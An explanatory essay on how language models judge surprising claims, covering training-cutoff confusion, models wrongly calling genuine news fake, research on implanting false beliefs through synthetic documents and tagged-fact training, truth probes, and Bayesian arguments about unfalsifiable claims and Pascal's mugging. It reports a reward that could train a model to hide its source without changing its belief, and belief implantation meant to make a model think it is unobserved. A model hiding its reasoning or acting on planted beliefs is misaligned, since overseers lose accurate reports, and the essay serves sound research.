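A model that assigns the capture a 24% probability should express uncertainty and run a search. If it assigns 0.03% instead, flatly denying the capture and skipping the search both seem reasonable. Even if it does search, that mistaken estimate leads it to conclude that the capture probably didn't happen, despite strong reports that it did.

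The chance of the capture adds up over the months only when the claim is that it has happened at some point. For a claim about one particular day, the prior is just the chance that it happened that day. The model should still be less sure what that chance is, because it has missed whatever led up to the event, such as a military build-up.

Because a model has no record of events after its training cutoff, it also has no record that would contradict false news from that period. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) puts false facts dated after the cutoff in a separate category because the model has "no prior to overcome". That is slightly overstated, since some later events are much less probable than others even when no record contradicts them.

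### How much time has passed

To make this correction, a model needs its cutoff date and today's date, and developers often supply both. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines the templates that six open models use to format conversations. All six templates print a fixed cutoff followed by a date, and five normally take the date from the computer's clock.

The current date given to a model and its stated training cutoff can each be wrong. With an older version of one software library, a Llama template falls back to 26 July 2024 whatever the real date is. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the stated cutoff can also be a few months too early, even when the model responds that it has no knowledge of later events. Such a response is therefore poor evidence of when the model's training data end.

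Stating the correct date in the prompt may not fully change which year a model treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways. They asked models for the year, and they had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" to find the first year for which the models preferred "is", "are" or "will" to "was" or "were". In models trained as assistants, both measures gave a year within one year of the post-training data cutoff. When the researchers stated a different year in the prompt, trying 351 in all, the year the models gave when asked matched it 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verbs matched it only 1.7% of the time.

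This might help explain how Gemini could read a date in its prompt and still treat it as the future. But the experiments used open models and measured verb tenses rather than beliefs about the news, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens in Gemini.

Post-training also affects how often a model declines to answer when it has no information. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), models refused to answer between 13% (Gemma 3 4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about events after their apparent cutoffs. Refusing is usually the right response unless the model can search. Gemini 3 Pro seems to refuse less often. On a separate test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer in 88% of the cases where it did not give the right one, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

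### False alarms on genuine news

Some models also reject true stories from well before their cutoff. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models genuine articles from a collection built around celebrity news and asked whether each was real or fake. The models saw only the text and could not search. They called this share of the genuine articles fake:

| Model | Entertainment news (1,421 articles) | Hard news (379 articles) |
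|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Few of the stories were improbable. Typical ones reported a celebrity's divorce or a couple's holiday in the Maldives, so surprise does not explain why GPT-5.2 rejected a fifth of them. Lai read the reasons that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave for 85 of their errors. The most common mistake, found in about a third of these, was to treat a claim about private life as false on the grounds that it could not be verified. In a quarter, the model treated entertainment journalism in general as unreliable. A few errors showed both patterns, and the rest showed neither clearly.

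Writing style does not seem to be the main cause. When Lai had 50 of the entertainment articles rewritten as sober news reports, the share that GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22% to 32%, and DeepSeek's stayed at 10%. Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism corrected about half of its errors, with no sign that it caught fewer fakes. The same instruction corrected only 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones. When Lai merely repeated the original prompt on the 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly rejected, DeepSeek still changed its answer on 94.

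The strength of a "fake" verdict as evidence depends on how often the model catches fake articles as well as on its false-alarm rate. DeepSeek called 51.3% of fake entertainment articles fake and had a false-alarm rate of 17.5%, so its "fake" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 3. Lai did not run this check on Claude or Gemini, and their low false-alarm rates could partly reflect a tendency to call almost anything real.

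The doubts about 2025 came from a different Gemini 3 model in a different setting, but the contrast with Gemini 3 Flash's 1% suggests that a model family can accept old news easily and still distrust recent news. An older result from *RealFactBench* (2025) is consistent with this. GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy was 70% on items from before 2024 and 49% on items the benchmark places after the model's cutoff. However, the later items may have been harder for other reasons, and the drop reflects both false claims that GPT-4o accepted and true claims that it rejected.

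The best evidence on late-2026 models comes from Zhang and Stadie's *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of AI systems that use news to make forecasts. The researchers first asked five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, about some 20 dated events from 2026 without letting them search, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them. But when the researchers showed four models news passages and asked whether they were fabricated, the models judged 46% of the genuine passages to be fabricated, with individual rates from 20% to 68%. They correctly identified 92% to 100% of the fabricated articles.

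A verdict of "fabricated" therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. If one news article in a hundred is fabricated, an article that these models flag still has about a 98% chance of being genuine. The models correctly identified 2026 events as outside their knowledge, yet they often labelled reports from that year as fabricated. A system that acts on such verdicts can lose genuine news. Zhang and Stadie's strongest defence against fake articles used a model to filter out suspicious passages, and it discarded 39% of the genuine news.

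The stock-market part of their archive was ordinary business news. Nobody seems to have tested models from late 2026 specifically on surprising events that happened. Their false-alarm rates could be higher for such events than for ordinary news, since surprising content is a further sign that a story may be invented.

### What a search changes

Search results deserve more weight than documents that a user pastes into a conversation. Karpathy could have faked his articles, but he could not easily have controlled what Google's search tool returned, so Gemini had some reason to trust the tool more. Gemini should still have given his articles some weight, because faking many articles that agree with one another takes much more effort than faking one picture, and few users would go to that trouble to mislead a chatbot about the year.

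A model can find accurate reports of an event and still reject them. In a test published by 5 January, the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) asked four chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed that he had. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but presented them as speculative and rejected the premise. The Tow Center got a correct answer from ChatGPT on the same day or soon after, so the error may have depended on the wording of the question or on chance.

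A search can also turn up fake images of a real event. After the raid, PolitiFact traced one circulating image to Google's image generator by its invisible watermark, while news outlets published real photographs of Maduro in US custody. A fake image is almost no evidence that the event was invented, because people also make fake images of real events, especially dramatic ones.

Empty search results are harder to interpret. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in which a small trained model combined the verdicts of two checkers running on GPT-4o. One checker examined only the video and its text, and the other searched the web. One genuine video reported that a man had fallen at a building site and a steel rod had gone in at his armpit and out at the back of his head. The first checker called this "highly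 improbable" and judged the video fake, although its instructions said that implausibility alone was not enough. The second found no matching news reports and also judged the video fake.

These were not isolated errors. The counts that Luo and colleagues report for their two collections of videos, FakeSV and FakeTT, give the following rates:

| | FakeSV: real called fake | FakeSV: fake called fake | FakeTT: real called fake | FakeTT: fake called fake |
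|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker without search | 6% | 50% | 36% | 55% |
| Checker with search | 40% | 71% | 51% | 86% |
| Combined verdict | 23% | 92% | 11% | 82% |

The checker that searched caught more fakes but also rejected many more genuine videos. The two checkers had different instructions, so search may not explain the whole difference. But Luo and colleagues found that the searching checker treated finding no reports of an event as evidence that it hadn't happened. They point out that local outlets may describe an accident in different words, and that many places get little coverage in English.

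An empty search is stronger evidence against a story when the story, if true, would be more likely to get coverage. Suppose a search would find reports of only 30% of real building-site accidents. An empty result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which only slightly lowers the odds that the accident was real. When another video claimed that an asteroid had struck the Moon, the same checker again found no reports and called the video fake, this time correctly. Every major outlet would have had news of a large impact within hours, so the empty result was strong evidence that the video was fake.

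The checker included a date in one of its search queries, "Moon struck by asteroid October 2023", although the video's caption gave none. GPT-4o's training data end at about that time, so the model may have treated October 2023 as the current date. A query like that could easily have missed coverage of a real event in 2024.

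## Repeating a claim and believing it

When Gemini 3 edited Alice Blair's newsletter, it took the facts in the text to be invented, but nothing in its edits showed this. A model can work with any claim without believing it. If a prompt states something absurd, the model may go along with it as an instruction, a role or a hypothesis, and its answers may look just like those of a model that accepts the claim.

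To tell these cases apart, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure "belief depth" in *Believe It or Not*. By "believe" they mean a pattern of behaviour and internal activity, and they use three tests to detect it.

One test of belief is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. Suppose researchers want a model to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They ask it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that can only repeat the claim would have no basis for including faster oven wear in the budget.

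The researchers also test whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. They tell it that its recent training included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also ask it to find the error in a passage that supports the claim, and have a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

The last test looks inside the model. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. With h for the activations, and w and b for numbers that researchers fit on statements they know to be true or false, the probe's output is:

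probe score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers then apply the probe to the claim and see whether its score is closer to those of known truths or known falsehoods.

### Four grades of implausibility

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims, which they sorted into four grades by how hard each should be to accept:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
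| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Only the egregious claims come close to extraordinary. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, centuries of astronomical measurements would be wrong.

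The researchers compared three ways of inserting a claim into Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a system prompt. Claude wrote 20 prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. Mechanistic editing changes the weights that link a subject to a fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model further on generated documents that all treat the claim as true. For each claim, the researchers mixed 40,000 such documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

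Mechanistic editing did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim without changing the others. Prompting looked much better at first, because the model used the prompted claims in its work unless they were egregious. But it often abandoned them when told to scrutinize its beliefs or when the second model argued back. It was right to abandon them, since only the prompt supported them.

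Claims from the synthetic documents mostly held up when challenged. The model defended them in debate, cited supporting details from its training documents and tried to persuade its opponent. The egregious claims held up less well. After training on the gravity documents, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

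Longer reasoning hardly helped the model reject false claims. The researchers repeated the document training on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the true claim and the false one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it switched, it usually moved to the true claim if the false one was egregious, and to the false claim if it was plausible.

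A claim's plausibility to the original model largely predicted whether training would succeed. The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question, which accounted for about 60% of the variation on most tests. The model's 1-to-10 rating of the claim's plausibility was a much weaker predictor.

The claims dated after the cutoff were especially easy to implant, partly because of how the researchers chose them. They took real events that were newsworthy and often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the event had not happened. The model often rated the false version as more likely even before it was trained on these claims, since it is usually safer to guess that nothing happened.

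### Forty thousand documents from one source

Under Bayes' rule, enough independent reports can overturn almost any prior. If the 40,000 documents were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.001, together they would multiply the odds by about 2 × 10¹⁷. But one program wrote them all from one brief, so a reader who knew their origin should count them as little more than a single report.

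Training does not correct for this. Models typically came to believe the more plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious ones. The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues saw little difference when they replaced the invented experts and institutions in the documents with famous real ones, or removed all affiliations. Documents instilled belief more effectively when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

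The documents still led models to believe their claims even when labelled as false. The researchers put a notice at the top of each one saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. A longer version also pointed out which parts were wrong. These notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the models easily spotted the notice and recognized that the document was false. Either they did not use this ability during training, or they absorbed the content anyway.

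A document that admits to being planted should have a likelihood ratio of about 1. But training rewards a model for predicting the document's next words, and learning the claim helps with that whether or not the document carries a label. That may be why the label did so little. It doesn't explain why the label worked for egregious claims, where the model had strong knowledge to the contrary.

Slocum and colleagues found a form of labelling that blocked belief at every grade. They trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents was less effective.

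### Playing a part

If pretending can keep a claim separate from a model's other beliefs, role-play should leave those beliefs mostly unchanged. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin in 1882. They collected false statements that each persona would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

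With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the persona every time. But prompts, examples and light fine-tuning barely raised the probe's score for the persona's false beliefs. Role-play did raise these scores relative to those for false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

Other kinds of training went deeper. In character training, a model learns to prefer in-character answers to its own usual ones and then studies descriptions of itself in the role. Emergent misalignment is a broad turn towards harmful behaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the table, the probe scale runs from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones:

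| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the misaligned model was tested on different claims. Its probe score rose most for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. The challenge was also mild, a single reply of "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Even so, the character-trained model defended its claims about as often as the misaligned one, while its probe score moved less than half as far, a difference that behaviour alone would not have revealed.

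Conversations can change probe readings without any training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers, then replayed scripted conversations to the model. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

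By the end, the direction had reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so false answers about chakras registered as more factual than true ones. Answers to general science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, mostly kept their positions. The reversal also occurred when the model had not written its side of the script. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

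This seems to conflict with the finding that a persona prompt barely changes a probe's output. The two studies used different models, topics and amounts of conversation, and any of these could explain the difference. The position of the text probably doesn't explain it, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed their statements in the model's own turn. If the reversal is general, a model that affirms a delusion after many messages may differ from the same model in a fresh chat internally as well as in its wording.

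The probe may also be measuring something other than truth. When Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction on ordinary questions and then told the model that it was "opposite day", the direction flipped, so it had evidently tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. They added opposite-day examples to the fitting data for the later experiments, but the chakra and consciousness conversations still reversed the direction.

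*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more exact form of the same confusion. If researchers fit a probe only on cases where the model complies with its instructions, the probe can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. Testing it on more cases of the same kind won't expose the problem. A probe fitted on a mixture of contexts, including some where the truth and the prescribed answer differ, separated true from false perfectly in the final layer of the main model tested.

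### Believing whatever a tag contains

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to train a single model that would believe any claim inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. Safety researchers could use such a model to study how an AI behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is testing it.

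The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts, in the same four grades of plausibility, and up to 500 documents about each. They prefixed each document with a tag containing the false fact it assumed. This taught the model, Qwen3-8B, to continue from any tagged fact as if it were true. They counted the model as believing a new fact only if it acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

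The belief rate on simple questions about facts not used in training rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. The rate on false claims from two public collections was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

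Some of the tagged claims were absurd. One was that the Titanic sank near Hawaii in 1925 after hitting a whale, and a model trained in this way described the ship's Pacific route and passenger list. Another was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history begins in California in 1976, the model replied that a rebranding in 2006 had caused the confusion.

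These beliefs were shallower than those produced by training on documents about a single claim. On 80 false facts, the original model still held the claim after two rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Models trained on one claim each held it even more often under the same kind of challenge. Egregious claims were among the least likely to survive pressure, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. Claims dated after the cutoff also held up poorly, because the model had no other information about the events and tended to attribute the claims to the prompt.

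Model size may also matter. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of tagged facts after similar training. But it did so without citing the prompt only 20% of the time or less, so it was mostly following the tag as an instruction.

### When a measure of belief becomes a target

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to stop the smaller model from citing its prompt. They rewarded a response only if it treated the tagged fact as true and never mentioned the tag. This raised the belief rate, and on some tests it matched the rate from single-claim training.

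They warn that the higher rate is harder to trust because the reward was almost the same as the measure. Training could have taught the model to keep quiet about the tag without changing how much it believed the fact. Their failed attempts illustrate the danger. In one run, the measured belief rate reached 100% after the model had almost stopped reasoning. With an earlier version of the reward, which gave credit for indirect references to the prompt, the model went along with the fact 95% of the time, but on direct questions most of those responses cited the prompt.

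For evidence that they had not trained against, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's activations partway through its computation into the words they point towards. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the tag, the count averaged 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the model trained on tagged facts. The trained model's count for true facts was almost the same, at 0.010.

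The low count supports the view that the model had stopped registering the fact as false, but counts are a weaker guide to how well individual claims hold up under challenge. Before the reinforcement learning, a fact's count was almost unrelated to how often the model held on to it when challenged. Afterwards, the model held on to facts with higher counts less often, with a correlation of −0.37.

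### Losing the protection of a prior

A claim's implausibility gave the original models some protection against believing it. Egregious claims took more documents to instill, were easier to dislodge, and were the only ones for which a warning label made a difference, which is roughly what a low prior should produce. The tag experiments show that further training can remove much of this protection, including for claims the training never mentioned.

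The effect also spread beyond the tag. Sutradhar and Roger placed false statements in a plain system prompt and counted the falsity words again. The count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, whose count inside the tag had fallen almost to zero.

Training on a single falsehood can make a model more credulous about unrelated things. Researchers asked whether various entities were real or fictional and calculated a credence from the probabilities of the two answers, much as the assent definition does with "yes" and "no".

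Some of the entities were invented, such as the Ondari River, the element vantalium and a spice called girran. On average, the original model gave these a 0.8% probability of being real. Across 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, the average was 34.3%. This training multiplied the odds by about 65, even though it had nothing to do with the invented names. The model trained on tagged facts did better, at 11.6%. All the models remained about 95% sure that real entities were real.

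An invented river is only mildly improbable, in that no reliable source mentions it, so the same factor may not apply to a miracle. Still, a developer who checked only whether a model had kept its knowledge of real things would have missed the change. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics also showed no clear loss in the model trained on tagged facts.

Developers do not normally train chatbots to believe falsehoods, but they often want chatbots to accept what a document or a customer's instructions state. Post-training that rewarded this without exception might weaken the same protection, though nobody has shown that ordinary post-training does so. A sensible precaution would be to include cases where the supplied material is absurd and the right response is to object. Sutradhar and Roger needed similar variety to keep the model from bringing up false facts where they did not belong,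 so they added ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag.

### False, or merely unknown

A low probe score could mean that a model represents a claim as false, or only that it has no information about it. Most truth probes cannot separate the two, because researchers fit them on true and false statements alone. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a model needs three categories. With K for what the model has learned, and ζ and ξ for chosen thresholds, a statement φ is:

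- true to the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false to the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds

To test this, the researchers invented entities that no model could have learned about, in statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They compared probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The usual two-way probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false, even when allowed to abstain. When asked directly, a model tended to overuse one of the three answers. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, chose "false" too often.

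Their own probe reads every token of a statement instead of only the last, and looks separately for signs of "true", "false" and "neither". It classified statements more accurately and worked better on new subjects. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so they do not form a single scale from false to true. Shifting a model's activations along the "true" direction changed the probability of correct words more than that of random words, which suggests that the model uses this information when it writes.

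So a linear probe can apparently distinguish false statements from those the model has learned nothing about, but this does not yet show that it can distinguish false statements from unknowable ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted a statement as "neither" because its names were new, so their probe may be detecting unfamiliar names. Having no information also differs from having a middling credence. A city that appears in no source probably does not exist, so the claim about Staakess deserves a low credence even though the model has learned nothing about the city.

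Familiarity affects how models handle such statements. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented entities with well-known fictional ones, such as Bikini Bottom, the cartoon city in the Pacific Ocean. They showed 21 models 100 statements about one kind of entity, then asked whether a true statement was correct, and counted how often the models stopped calling it true. For statements about cities, the median rate was 51% to 53% after invented entities and 17% to 27% after fictional ones.

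In these cases the models were too disbelieving, since a list of imaginary cities is no evidence that a real city is somewhere else. The models chose from three lettered answers, including "neither true nor false", and a page of nonsense may just have made that option seem more suitable.

Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which fewer than 8% of true statements stopped being classified as true. In that version, they changed the labels used to fit the probe and did not show the model any new text. The low figure therefore mainly measures the probe's stability, and does not establish that the models' internal beliefs stayed firm while their answers wavered.

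Claims about an undetectable spirit would better test whether a probe can identify claims that cannot be known to be true or false. Spirits appear often in every model's training data, so the words are familiar, but no observation could confirm or refute the claims. If the third signal responds only to unfamiliar names, a three-way probe should classify claims about the spirit as true or false, while still classifying claims about Staakess as "neither".

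## Claims that no evidence could count against

No observation can count against an unfalsifiable claim, such as the claim that an undetectable spirit inhabits a chair and affects nothing, and it follows that none can support it either. With H for the claim and E for any possible observation, the laws of probability require that:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A person's credence in a claim before an observation is the average of the credences they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If one result would raise their credence, another must lower it. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to the claim that a healer's prayers work, and thinks a patient has an even chance of recovering. If a recovery would raise that credence to 15%, a failure to recover must lower it to 5%. A believer whose credence would not fall after a failure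 to recover can't count a recovery as evidence for the claim.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the Sun would bend passing starlight, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have proved it wrong. He contrasted it with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. Freud's followers could explain the murderer by repression and the rescuer by sublimation, and Adler's could explain both by feelings of inferiority. If a theory fits both acts equally well, observing one of them gives it little support.

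Popper proposed falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of thought, not truth from falsehood. Being unfalsifiable does not by itself make a claim improbable. The claim that an undetectable spirit is in a chair is unfalsifiable, but so is the claim that no such spirit is there, and most people are nearly certain of the second claim.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence made language models less confident in their answers and less accurate. The questions had known answers, so the result may not apply to unfalsifiable claims, such as those about spirits, but it suggests that a model's confidence in such claims could change as irrelevant text accumulates.

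### Russell's teapot

In a 1952 essay, the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell thought it absurd to conclude that nobody should doubt it. A claim that no one can disprove keeps its prior probability, which is tiny for the teapot because teapots are made on Earth and do not get into orbit by themselves.

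Russell's teapot is falsifiable in principle, since enough space probes could search the region, but it can't be checked in practice. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that it is a poor comparison for God because people have good evidence against the teapot, since somebody would have had to launch it and the launch would have made the news. Russell's example still defeats the argument that people should believe whatever they can't disprove, but a prior for God has to come from somewhere else.

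Russell added that if ancient books affirmed the teapot's existence and schools taught it, doubting it would seem eccentric. Such a tradition would also fill a language model's training data with confident statements about the teapot, whether or not it existed.

### Excuses for missing evidence

Many claims start out testable and become unfalsifiable as their defenders explain away each failed test. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Carl Sagan describes a man who says a dragon lives in his garage. Visitors see nothing, so he says the dragon is invisible. When they suggest spreading flour to catch its footprints, he says the dragon floats. When they suggest an infrared sensor, he says its fire gives off no heat.

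Each addition makes the story longer, and the probability of the whole is:

P(dragon and excuse) = P(dragon) × P(excuse | dragon)

The last factor is never more than 1, so an invisible dragon can't be more probable than a dragon. The longer story may still sound more convincing, because it has an answer to every objection.

An excuse also can't restore the credence that a failed test has removed. Suppose a listener generously gives a 1% credence to a ghost in an attic, and thinks a real ghost would have a 90% chance of being the kind that shows up on camera. The owner films the attic all night, and no ghost appears.

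| | Before filming | After a blank film |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost that a camera would record | 0.9% | 0% |
| Ghost that a camera would not record | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| No ghost | 99% | 99.9% |

The blank film lowers the listener's credence in the ghost from 1% to about 0.1%. The owner then explains that ghosts do not show up on film. This does not raise the listener's credence again, because the remaining 0.1% was already credence in a ghost that does not show up on film. If he had said so beforehand, the blank film would have made no difference, but his claim would have started at 0.1%.

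Some excuses for failed predictions turn out to be right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where to look, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. The excuse was plausible because astronomers already knew of several planets, and a search could have shown it was wrong. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, and nobody ever found it.

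Conspiracy theories often include a reason why evidence for them is missing. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) quotes a common definition of such a theory as one that explains an event by the schemes of powerful people who try to hide their role. Believers can take missing evidence as a sign of a good cover-up. But evidence of a plot is also missing when there was no plot, so its absence can at best leave the theory as likely as it was before.

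### When an assertion still counts

A person's word can be evidence even for a claim nobody can check, such as a story about a strange light on a country road, as long as people tell such stories more often when they are true than when they are false.

A spirit that affects nothing can't affect what people say about it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many people vouch for it. If someone replies that the spirit spoke to her, she has changed the claim. A spirit that speaks to people has effects, and hearing nothing from it would be evidence against it, if only slight.

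The story of Guan's river village tests how models treat such remarks. When the prompt said that a forecaster credited his success to a river spirit, DeepSeek-V3's credence in spiritual claims that nobody had endorsed rose from 7% to about 30%, and Llama's rose from almost zero to 21%. Qwen's stayed near zero. A villager might credit a spirit whether or not spirits exist, so his remark is weak evidence that they do. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama may have taken it as a hint that the story was set in a world with spirits.

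Guan also had the forecaster credit an "intuitive sense" of the river, which is just as hard to check but involves no spirit. His advantage on natural causes was 19 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 in Qwen when he read a measuring post, but 11 in both when he credited intuition. Crediting the spirit reduced the advantage by less in both models. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from using a method that nobody can check.

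### Pascal's mugging

Someone who makes a claim that nobody can check may also promise a reward or threaten a disaster. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A large enough reward or disaster can then outweigh almost any doubt about the claim.

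Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and each additional arrow makes the number vastly larger.

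Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a reward. His mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal may hand over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger will use magic to repay him tomorrow. Pascal gives one in 10 quadrillion to the claim that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise he made. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. With p for the credence, V for the promised value and c for the cost, the expected gain is:

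p × V − c = (1/10¹⁶) × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

One reply is that credence should shrink as the promise grows. Pascal tries this early on, allowing a one in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet but a much lower chance of 2,000 times. The mugger gets around this by asking, before he says what he is promising, how likely he is to keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal should have refused to give one figure for promises of every size. If his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, so that his credence in a promise of value V is never more than k/V for some fixed k, the promise's expected value never exceeds k. If k is less than the value of the wallet, Pascal can keep his wallet.

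Explaining why credence should fall that fast is harder. A common approach favours simpler hypotheses by halving the prior for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. Yudkowsky points out that this lowers the prior far too slowly, because one more arrow adds only a few bits but makes the number of victims unimaginably larger. He considers an extra penalty for hypotheses that require huge computations, but doubts that it leads to true beliefs. It would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computing.

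Robin Hanson suggested another reason in a comment quoted in Wikipedia's article on the problem. He proposed that harm to vast numbers of people has little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to cause. One way to develop this is to suppose that N people exist. Very few of them can control what happens to all N, so the chance that any particular person can is roughly 1/N, which cancels the size of the threat.

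But a person who avoids the mugging this way could never learn that the mugger was telling the truth, because a credence that low is practically zero. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky and displays the machinery behind it. The person might be hallucinating, and if the chance of such a hallucination is one in a billion, the likelihood ratio of the experience is at most a billion. With a prior of one in 3↑↑↑↑3, the probability would still be practically zero after an update of that size.

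Other replies keep the credence but change the rule for acting on it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues for disregarding some probabilities entirely, but concedes that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Small risks can also add up, so someone who ignores a one-in-a-million danger on every journey may face a serious risk over many journeys. Another reply is to cap how valuable any outcome can be, but then a person would see no reason to save more lives once the cap was reached.

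One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might just as well kill the people if he did get the money. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference in probability between the two outcomes would be enough to settle whether to pay.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) replaces expected value with a weaker rule, which forbids only options that are stochastically dominated. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level. Under this rule Pascal may refuse to pay the mugger, because paying doesn't dominate keeping the wallet. If he keeps it, he is certain to stay as well off as he is now, and if he pays, he is almost certain to lose a happy day.

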